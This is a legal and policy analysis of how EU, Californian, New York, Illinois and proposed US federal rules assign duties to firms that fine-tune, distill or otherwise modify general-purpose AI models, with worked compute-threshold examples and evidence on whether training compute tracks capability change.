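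Nearly all modifiers stay below the threshold and have no duties as model providers. In a scenario from the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company fine-tunes a model modestly and sells it as a chatbot under its own brand. The company is the provider of the chatbot, and the original developer keeps the duties for the model. CMS suggests that such companies record why their changes fall below the threshold.

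The original developer presumably has to consider these smaller modifications in its risk assessment. The European Commission exempts it from foreseeing the effects of very large modifications, and that exemption would make little sense if it did not have to foresee the effects of any. But it is unclear whether a lightly modified version still counts as the original developer's model. The Commission's definition of a model's lifecycle covers only what the provider does or commissions, and "different considerations" apply when someone else modifies the model.

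The Commission counts an incident as serious if a model directly or indirectly leads to serious harm to someone's health, as happened to the man in intensive care in the hospital example. If the uncensored version is still the American company's model, the company has to report the case once it learns of it. Otherwise nobody has to report it under the model rules, since neither the French supplier nor the anonymous user is a provider of a model. The word "indirectly" favours treating the version as the company's model, though the company would surely contest that.

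### High-risk systems and Article 25

An AI system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface and a database. The Act puts heavy duties on providers of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The French supplier is the provider of its own software from the start, as the start-up is of its health chatbot. If their products count as high-risk medical devices, they will owe these duties once the high-risk rules apply, however little compute they used.

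The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a firm can become the provider of somebody else's system: rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

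CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies this definition to several hypothetical cases. In one, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff start using it for internal promotions, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification.

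CERRE is much less sure about smaller changes. The retailer might retrain the tool every year on recent applications, which could shift its performance between demographic groups. The retailer might also lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, which could change the risk without changing code or data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. In CERRE's analysis, a lot depends on which changes the first conformity assessment anticipated. The vendor decides how broadly to write that assessment, so it has some control over who will have to reassess the system later.

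In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital connects four systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' risk before an operation, and its vendor updates it within a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But a second system uses these scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, and it may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. As with the successive fine-tuners in the previous section, each change can pass the test while the combined result gets worse.

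General-purpose chatbots fit Article 25 badly because they have no conformity assessment to compare a modification with. A company that connects to a chatbot through an API and writes a prompt for ranking CVs has clearly changed the chatbot's purpose, and becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool. The company's status is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in human resources uses it to compare candidates. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. It also doubts that Article 25 works for AI agents, which may drift into a high-risk task that nobody chose.

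The Act therefore treats changes to models and changes to systems very differently. A firm can retrain a model with 30% of the original compute without taking on any of the duties of its provider, but it can become the provider of a high-risk system by writing one page of instructions.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 25 but did not change the duties in Articles 53 to 55. When a new provider takes over a system under Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the amended text, it must still give the new provider documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. Anyone who supplies a component of a high-risk system, expressly including an AI model, must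 also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access the supplier will give. Once Article 25 applies, authorities will be able to fine companies that break either rule.

Oddly, this means a firm that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool will have a clearer right to information about the underlying model than a firm that retrains a systemic-risk model and has to assess dangers to the whole EU.

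The original provider of a system can avoid the duty to help its successor by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one, but the separate duty to make a written agreement has no such exception. The provider has a second reason to rule out high-risk uses, because the Commission's draft guidance of 19 May treats a system as high-risk if its provider advertises it for broad use without excluding them, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Sellers of general chatbots will probably exclude these uses routinely, and both companies that Endal and colleagues describe already do.

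The regulation also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider that did not intend its system to generate such material breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable "without requiring significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. Someone who alters a system to generate such material and puts it on the market breaks the ban however little compute the change took. The regulation does not define a significant technical modification, so removing a model's refusals, which takes some skill but almost no compute, might or might not count as one.

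Most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

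### Modified versions of older models

The model duties have their own grace period, which gives providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Lawyers have argued about whether it also protects a firm that modifies such a model after 2 August 2025.

In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (1 July 2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons argued that it would be farcical for a minor tweak to bring duties while the entire original model was still exempt. It added that a modifier could not meaningfully document changes to a model that had no regulatory documentation, and that competitors or customers could sue the modifier immediately while the original developer remained protected.

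The Commission's guidelines came out 17 days later and removed much of the problem, because a minor tweak brings no duties under the one-third rule. The argument about documentation still holds, because Recital 109 has modifiers add to existing documentation, and the developer of an older model may not have written any yet. Even later on, the Commission does not expect that developer to retrain the model or recover lost information about the training data where that is impossible or disproportionately hard, provided the developer discloses and justifies the gap.

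In November 2025, Endal and colleagues still listed it as unclear whether modifiers' duties apply yet. The Act's wording suggests that they do, since a modifier's version counts as a new model. When EU legislators rewrote the neighbouring paragraph on high-risk systems in July 2026, they left the relevant paragraph unchanged. A modifier above the threshold should therefore assume that its duties apply now. The dispute affects very few firms and will hardly matter after August 2027.

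### Enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce risks or recall a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same rule applies to the largest developers and to a modifier that has become a provider, so a modifier with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, although 3% of its turnover is only €600,000. Under the high-risk rules, the maximum for small firms is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms, but it doesn't apply to fines for model providers. The Commission is unlikely to fine a small firm close to the maximum for incomplete paperwork, and it may count adherence to the Code of Practice in a provider's favour.

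Becoming a model provider can also change who supervises a firm's products. Under the amended Act, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A fine-tuner below the threshold generally answers to a national authority for its chatbot, while one above it would probably answer to the AI Office for both the chatbot and the model. National authorities supervise medical devices and some other systems in either case.

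The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, takes the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative where they need one.

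Nothing public indicates that any of the requests went to a modifier, and probably none did, since the Commission thinks few modifications meet its criterion. If a firm did cross the threshold with an ordinary model, the AI Office might not know, because only providers of systemic-risk models have to notify the Commission. The office would have to find out from a complaint, a whistleblower or its own research.

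## How US statutes treat modified models

The EU threshold for modifiers exists only in guidance. A year before that guidance, California's legislature tried to put one in a statute with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill passed both houses at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted frontier laws that contain much less about modified models. Whether those laws cover someone who fine-tunes another company's model depends on an ambiguous sentence about counting compute, so SB 1047 is still the clearest American attempt at a rule.

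### Covered models and derivatives in SB 1047

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model could become a "covered model" in two ways:

- Someone trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost above $100 million.
- Someone fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million.

A firm that used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify a model became the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties of a company that had trained one from scratch. Few modifiers would have reached that threshold, which is about four-fifths of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

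A version below that line was meant to be a "covered model derivative", and the original developer stayed responsible for it. Derivatives also included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered without fine-tuning, for instance by giving the model new tools or removing its safeguards. The person who made a derivative had no duties under the bill.

The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of the cost, using average cloud prices at the start of the work. With the chips from the earlier examples, which manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the fine-tuning line comes to

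3 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 21 million chip-hours

Reaching the compute threshold would cost a modifier about $42 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The modifier would pass the $10 million cost threshold at roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, well before the compute threshold, so the compute threshold would have decided nearly every case. The cost threshold would have mattered only if the price fell below 48 cents. The two thresholds are much closer together for original training. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million at $2, and the cost threshold becomes the deciding one once the price drops below $1.44.

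Computation tends to get cheaper, and the bill would have raised both dollar amounts with inflation. Over time, the $100 million condition would therefore probably have become harder to meet than the compute condition. A new model trained with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP would then have cost too little to be a covered model. Someone who fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would not have become a developer either, because the second route would have applied only to fine-tuning a covered model.

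The definition of a derivative also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. A hobbyist who spent $200 retraining a covered model to remove its refusals would then have produced neither a covered model nor a derivative. Removing the refusals by editing the weights without training would have produced a derivative regardless of cost.

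The legislature can hardly have intended this. The June draft had no dollar figure for fine-tuning in either definition, and the legislature seems to have added the same condition to both. A court might well have ignored the condition for derivatives, since the bill was to be construed liberally in line with its purposes. Even read literally, the bill would have required the original developer to test how "post-training modifications" affected the risk, and it defined that term to include all fine-tuning.

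### From every copy to a fixed number

When Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, any modified copy of a model counted as a derivative, no matter how much work went into it. Only an independently trained model fell outside the category. By early June, the bill no longer treated a version as a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original model's training compute.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed replacing the 25% test with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee also closed a loophole by rewriting the duties to cover models and derivatives together. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most of the duties without requiring that anyone else own or run them, so a developer could have copied its own model to other machines and claimed the exemption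 for the copy.

The committee had serious doubts about the new threshold, which left the original developer responsible for the safety of versions fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original compute. It wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". According to a leaked specification, which the committee treated as roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own documentation described changes in behaviour after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put those examples at about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the leaked training figure.

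The committee didn't lower the threshold in response, but it proposed letting a state body revise both compute thresholds from 2027 as evidence came in. The final bill gave this task to the Government Operations Agency. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, and if it had failed to issue regulations, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

A lower threshold might not have helped. It would have relieved the original developer of duties for more modified versions, but it would also have put frontier-developer duties on people who had trained a model on a few hundred examples. The committee's own figures suggest that no compute threshold can separate harmless modifications from dangerous ones.

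### The fixed line and the European third

In June 2024, California replaced a threshold based on a share of the original model's compute with a fixed number. The Commission did the reverse in July 2025. For a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, the two thresholds are nearly the same, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP in California and about 3.3 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule. They differ more for much larger or smaller models.

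Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a second firm fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The second firm's compute exceeds California's fixed threshold and would have cost about $56 million at the assumed price, so under SB 1047 the firm would have become the developer of a new covered model. It would remain below the EU threshold for the same model, which is 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose the original model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 8 × 10^24. That exceeds the EU threshold of 6.7 × 10^24, so the modifier becomes a provider. Because the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models. Under SB 1047, nobody would have owed any duties, because the original was not a covered model.

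For every model that SB 1047 covered, a modifier would have reached California's compute line before the EU's, because a third of any amount above 10^26 FLOP is more than 3 × 10^25. Only the EU rule can apply to models below 10^26. California would have regulated fewer models but been stricter with the firms that modified them. The gap between the two lines would have widened over time, because California's fixed line is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 3% for one trained with 10^27.

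A fixed compute threshold is easier for a modifier to apply than a relative one. The modifier only has to know that the original is a covered model, not exactly how much compute was used to train it, which the developer may keep secret. The Commission argues for a relative threshold because training on the same documents takes more compute for a larger model. Under SB 1047, if two firms had made the same change to different covered models, one could have exceeded the threshold while the other did not, only because its model had more weights.

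Neither rule deals with firms that modify a model one after another. If two unconnected firms each added 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a covered model, neither would have reached California's threshold. But in California the original developer would at least have remained responsible for the modified model.

### What the original developer owed for derivatives

The bill limited some duties to copies the developer controlled and applied others to every copy, including those that third parties had downloaded and modified.

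| Duty of the original developer | Derivatives it covered |
|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those under the developer's control |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those under the developer's control |
| Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Those under the developer's control |
| Test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
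| Take reasonable care to build in safeguards against critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care that harmful actions can be traced to the model | All |
| Withhold the model if it or a derivative poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |

Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would not have covered the patient in the hospital example, for either of two reasons. One person's injury is not a critical harm, and the American company's model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

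The duty to withhold the model mattered most for a company planning an open-weight release. The company would have had to consider what the model could do after someone removed its refusals, and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. It could not have defended the release by showing that its own version refused dangerous requests.

The company also couldn't have used its licence to pass this responsibility to modifiers, because the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's compute cost, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. At the assumed price, a first penalty for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could have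 reached about $28 million, in addition to any damages.

The bill limited the original developer's responsibility. It covered only harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. If someone had combined the model with other software, the model also had to have materially contributed to that software's ability to do harm. The duties mostly required reasonable care, which courts would have judged partly by comparing the developer's precautions with those for similarly powerful models.

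A modifier that exceeded the fine-tuning threshold took on these duties for the new version. The original developer's safety protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

### The open-source objection and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control, which would make it harder to publish weights. It wanted liability to fall on users who intended harm. It also objected to the shutdown duty, which many people in open-source AI took to mean that every downloadable model needed a built-in kill switch. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar case against the bill in *Fortune* that August, adding that no developer can predict every use of its model.

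The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Supporters answered the objection about shutdowns by changing the text. Under the Assembly committee's amendments, a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, and derivatives outside the developer's control were exempt. The June text still listed "a covered model" without specifying whose copy. The final bill limited this to models the developer controlled, so the objection no longer had any basis in the text.

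The supporters' answer on liability was weaker. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they affected only models that cost more than $100 million in compute, followed assessments the developers already claimed to perform, and prohibited a release only in extreme cases. This was a good answer for start-ups fine-tuning somebody else's model, which the bill would rarely have affected, but less reassuring for a company like Meta, which would have had to predict what strangers might do with a published model. If the model could help with a biological weapon once its refusals were removed, the bill might well have prohibited its release. Supporters would have considered that the bill's purpose, so the two sides disagreed more about whether such releases should happen than about what the text meant.

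Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and he wanted regulation based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. None of his reasons concerned derivatives or open weights, but his objection about size also applies to the fine-tuning threshold, since a modifier can make a dangerous change with very little compute.

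### SB 53 and the sentence about counting

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend a different approach. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the group's report emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

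The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, dropped the cost conditions and left out derivatives. It addresses fine-tuning only in its definition of a frontier model, where the compute counted towards the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

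The sentence is easy to apply when one company does all the training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis of New York's almost identical wording, also concludes that later training can push a model over the threshold when the first run did not.

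The law is much less clear when the fine-tuner is a different company. On a cumulative reading, "the developer" is whoever modifies the model, and the "preceding" model can be anyone's. The fine-tuner has then trained a frontier model if its own compute plus the original developer's exceeds 10^26 operations. The wording gives this reading some support, since the legislature could have written "its own earlier model". The reading would also stop companies from avoiding the law by dividing a training run between them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative, but that description fits equally well if only a single developer's compute is counted.

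On the other reading, a company counts only the compute it has used itself. The neighbouring definition of a "frontier developer" supports this reading better, because it covers a person who has trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use", enough computing power to meet the threshold. A firm that downloads a model has not used the compute somebody else used to train it. If the cumulative reading were right, the quoted clause would add nothing, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would qualify without it.

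The table applies both readings, and the two earlier rules, to four modifications by an outside firm. It shows whether the modifier takes on the duties of a model provider or developer.

| Original compute + modification | EU one-third rule | SB 1047 | SB 53, own compute only | SB 53, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 + 4 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | No |
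| 9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 + 10^20 | No | No | No | Yes |

The third row is the US counterpart of the EU case in which a model passes the systemic-risk threshold only after someone else modifies it. Only the cumulative reading makes anyone responsible for that model, but it also covers the fourth row, where the modifier has done about as much training as the French hospital supplier. The word "material" might exclude the compute used for trivial changes from the total, but the fourth row would still be covered because the original run exceeds the threshold by itself. To cover the third row without the fourth, the legislature would have needed to set a minimum amount of fine-tuning, like the one in SB 1047.

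The reading that counts only a company's own compute is therefore probably right. It gives effect to every clause and fits the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The opposite rule would have been simple to write, but SB 53 doesn't include it. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball does, making a person who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights the developer of the fine-tuned model. Under the own-compute reading, an outside firm becomes a frontier developer only if its own training uses more than 10^26 FLOP, over three times SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold.

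### The $500 million line and changes by the developer itself

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and, when it deploys a new model, publish a short transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

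Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, so the ambiguity is less of a threat to small firms. If a court adopted the cumulative reading, a start-up that fine-tuned a frontier model would owe a transparency report but would not risk a fine for omitting it. A whistleblower employee could still sue the start-up for retaliation.

Large companies outside the AI industry have more reason to care, because the revenue threshold counts all revenue, not just AI income. Under the cumulative reading, a large supermarket chain that fine-tuned an open frontier model for customer service would be a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a framework for managing the risk that its model could help someone build biological weapons. This odd result is another argument against the cumulative reading.

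A developer that changes its own model faces a different test. It must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The statute does not define the phrase, but each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could choose a compute figure, a rise in test scores or something vaguer, and would then have to follow its own rule or risk a penalty. This flexibility is sensible while nobody has a good measure of change, but it means two companies could make the same update and only one would have to report it.

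California law has no equivalent of the duties SB 1047 would have given developers for versions of their models modified by others. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its" frontier models, but it is unclear, as in the EU, whether a model is still the developer's after someone else has retrained it. The framework's security practices cover only unreleased weights.

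By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how easily people can tell in advance whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The sentence about counting makes coverage hard to predict, so the department has a good reason to suggest clearer wording. Unlike the agency in SB 1047, it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

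### New York's distillation clause

The first printed New York State Senate version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act treated any model produced by distilling a frontier model as a frontier model itself. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability using a small part of the original compute, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most distilled models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, added a minimum. A distilled model counted as a frontier model only if its own training cost more than $5 million, or about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the assumed price. The clause would still have affected few outside firms, because the duties applied only to a "large developer" that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have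 made a frontier model but owed no duties for it, and would have needed to make 17 such models to pass the $100 million limit. The clause would mainly have affected the leading developers, whose smaller models are often distilled from their larger ones.

Under the June text, a buyer also took over a developer's duties if the developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model. An open-weight licence does not transfer all those rights, so the original developer would have kept its duties after publishing the weights.

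The other rule dealt with harm done by someone else. The harm counted as the developer's only if all of the following were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in it.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

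If someone had removed an open model's refusals and used the model in an attack, the developer could hardly have claimed that the removal was unexpected, because many such versions are online. It would have had a better argument that an attack was not a probable consequence of the release, or that no design available at the time would have prevented the removal.

None of these provisions survived. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced most of the act's text with California's and, as Cooley explains, removed the distillation clause, the cost thresholds and the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

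The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same definition of a frontier developer, rule for counting compute and $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. A distilled model is therefore a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Someone could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the original model, but it leaves the original model's weights unchanged, and the legislature deleted the clause that would have settled the question.

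New York's act differs from California's SB 53 in three ways that matter for modifiers. First, it defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so firms that deliberately divided a training run between them could count as one developer. SB 53 does not contain that definition. Second, the act preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, which a developer would surely do if several others had modified the model. Third, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so it may be able to clarify how the act applies to fine-tuners without new legislation.

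The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether the act covers them. This advice is reasonable given the act's wording, even if most of these companies will conclude that they are not covered.

### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026. Its act goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on the same day as New York's.

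The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final act, copies California's sentence about counting computing power but defines a frontier developer more briefly. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model. It omits California's clause about what "the person has used", which is the best argument against the cumulative reading there. A fine-tuner could still argue that the Illinois definition applies only if its own training used that much computing power. But the specifications include the original training run, so the cumulative reading is easier to defend in Illinois than in the other two states.

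The audit could also make it harder for a large developer to apply its definition of "substantially modified" selectively. The engrossed text contains the same duty to report on substantially modified versions, and has an outside auditor check compliance with it from 2028. The auditor would examine whether the developer had followed its own definition, but could not replace a lenient definition with a stricter one.

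Congress has passed neither of two relevant proposals. One of them, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, is a June 2026 discussion draft that defines "material modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office. The California, New York and Illinois laws use similar words without defining them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft adds a revenue threshold for all frontier developers, which would exclude small fine-tuners however courts counted the compute. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, likely including the three states' provisions on counting compute.

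The other proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has a threshold of 10^26 operations that counts the original training and major updates, much like the state laws, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, an exception that also appears in SB 53. The exception protects an original developer when a product built around its model causes the harm, unless the model itself supplied the dangerous ability.

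According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

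## Whether training compute measures how much a model has changed

The one-third rule, SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold and the way newer state laws count compute are all based on the assumption that a model changes more when a modifier uses more compute. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and promises to keep looking for criteria that smaller firms could apply fairly easily. The evidence suggests that compute is a decent indicator of very large modifications but nearly useless for detecting small ones.

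### The case for counting compute

Compute is known before training starts, and it is also easy to check. The calculation takes a few minutes, and the AI Office could check the answer against the cloud bill. Two experts may never agree on whether a model has become significantly more capable, but if they know the number of weights and tokens, they will get about the same FLOP figure. This matters most for small firms, which can rule themselves out as providers without paying for an evaluation.

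There is also some evidence that compute tracks change as long as the method and data stay the same. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, trained one of its coding models. In a preliminary experiment, Cursor trained a small Qwen model on code with three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Versions that had become better at predicting Cursor's code scored higher after reinforcement learning.

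On the full-size model, the prediction error fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training. If every doubling brings the same improvement, going from 1% to 2% of the original compute changes the model as much as going from 30% to 60%. A modifier would then have made most of its changes long before it reached the threshold of a third of the original compute. This is only one measure of change in one training run, but such diminishing returns are common in machine learning.

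### Large improvements from very little compute

The classic evidence against using training compute to measure how much a model has changed is a 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It reviews ways of improving a model after its initial training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that breaks a task into steps for the model), picking the best of several answers, and generating better training data.

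These techniques improve different tasks, so the researchers converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor g by which the developer would have had to multiply the original training compute C to get the same benchmark score without the technique:

score with the technique at C = score without it at g × C

The paper estimates how much extra training compute each technique was worth, using published results rather than new experiments. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

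A developer would get a fivefold gain by adding four times the original compute, which is twelve times the EU's one-third threshold. The modifier could get the same gain with less than a thirtieth of the compute at that threshold.

The comparison overstates the problem a little, because each gain applies only to the tasks a technique helps with. A model that has learned to use a web browser may match a much larger model at looking up facts but be no better at chemistry than before. Prompting, scaffolding and picking the best answer also don't change the weights, so they aren't modifications of the model and no threshold for fine-tuners could cover them. The models in the review are now several generations old.

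Work on reasoning models has since widened the gap. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems with worked solutions written by a Google model, a very small-scale form of distillation. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. At the chip speed in the earlier examples, that is about 10^19 FLOP, or three millionths of what Alibaba used to train the original model. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15.

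The model probably had most of this ability already, and the 1,000 examples probably only taught it to think for longer before answering. This matters for the original developer, who could have discovered the ability by running the same cheap experiment, but it matters much less to a regulator worried about what people can do with the modified model.

Researchers have had a similar debate about reinforcement learning, which some think mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If so, the average score should rise, but the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts should stay about the same. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both rose throughout training. So a large reinforcement learning run can probably extend what a model can do, and the amount of compute does seem to matter here.

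But compute is a bad guide for comparing different methods, because a method that uses less of it can change a model more. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of improving the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on the 2024 edition of the same competition. It scored 73% when DeepSeek instead used distillation, which took less compute and involved fine-tuning the model on about 800,000 examples written by the much larger R1 model. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still do worse than distillation.

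Compute also doesn't show whether a modification made a model more or less capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can produce a modest gain or a drastic loss. Modifiers can also weaken a model's safeguards with far less compute than any threshold in these laws.

### Cursor's Composer under the one-third rule

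The Commission thought that few modifications would meet its criterion. By their maker's own figures, at least two do.

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying which model it had started from. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users then spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had built on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind this open model, describes it in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) as a general-purpose agent that works with text and images. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership.

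Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi model with more training. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share of the compute at 85%.

If a modifier contributes a share s of the final model's compute, it has added s ÷ (1 − s) times the original compute. The added compute is more than a third of the original when s is more than a quarter.

| | Cursor's share of the compute | Added compute ÷ original compute | Multiple of the one-third line |
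|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 75% | 3 | 9 |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 5.7 | 17 |

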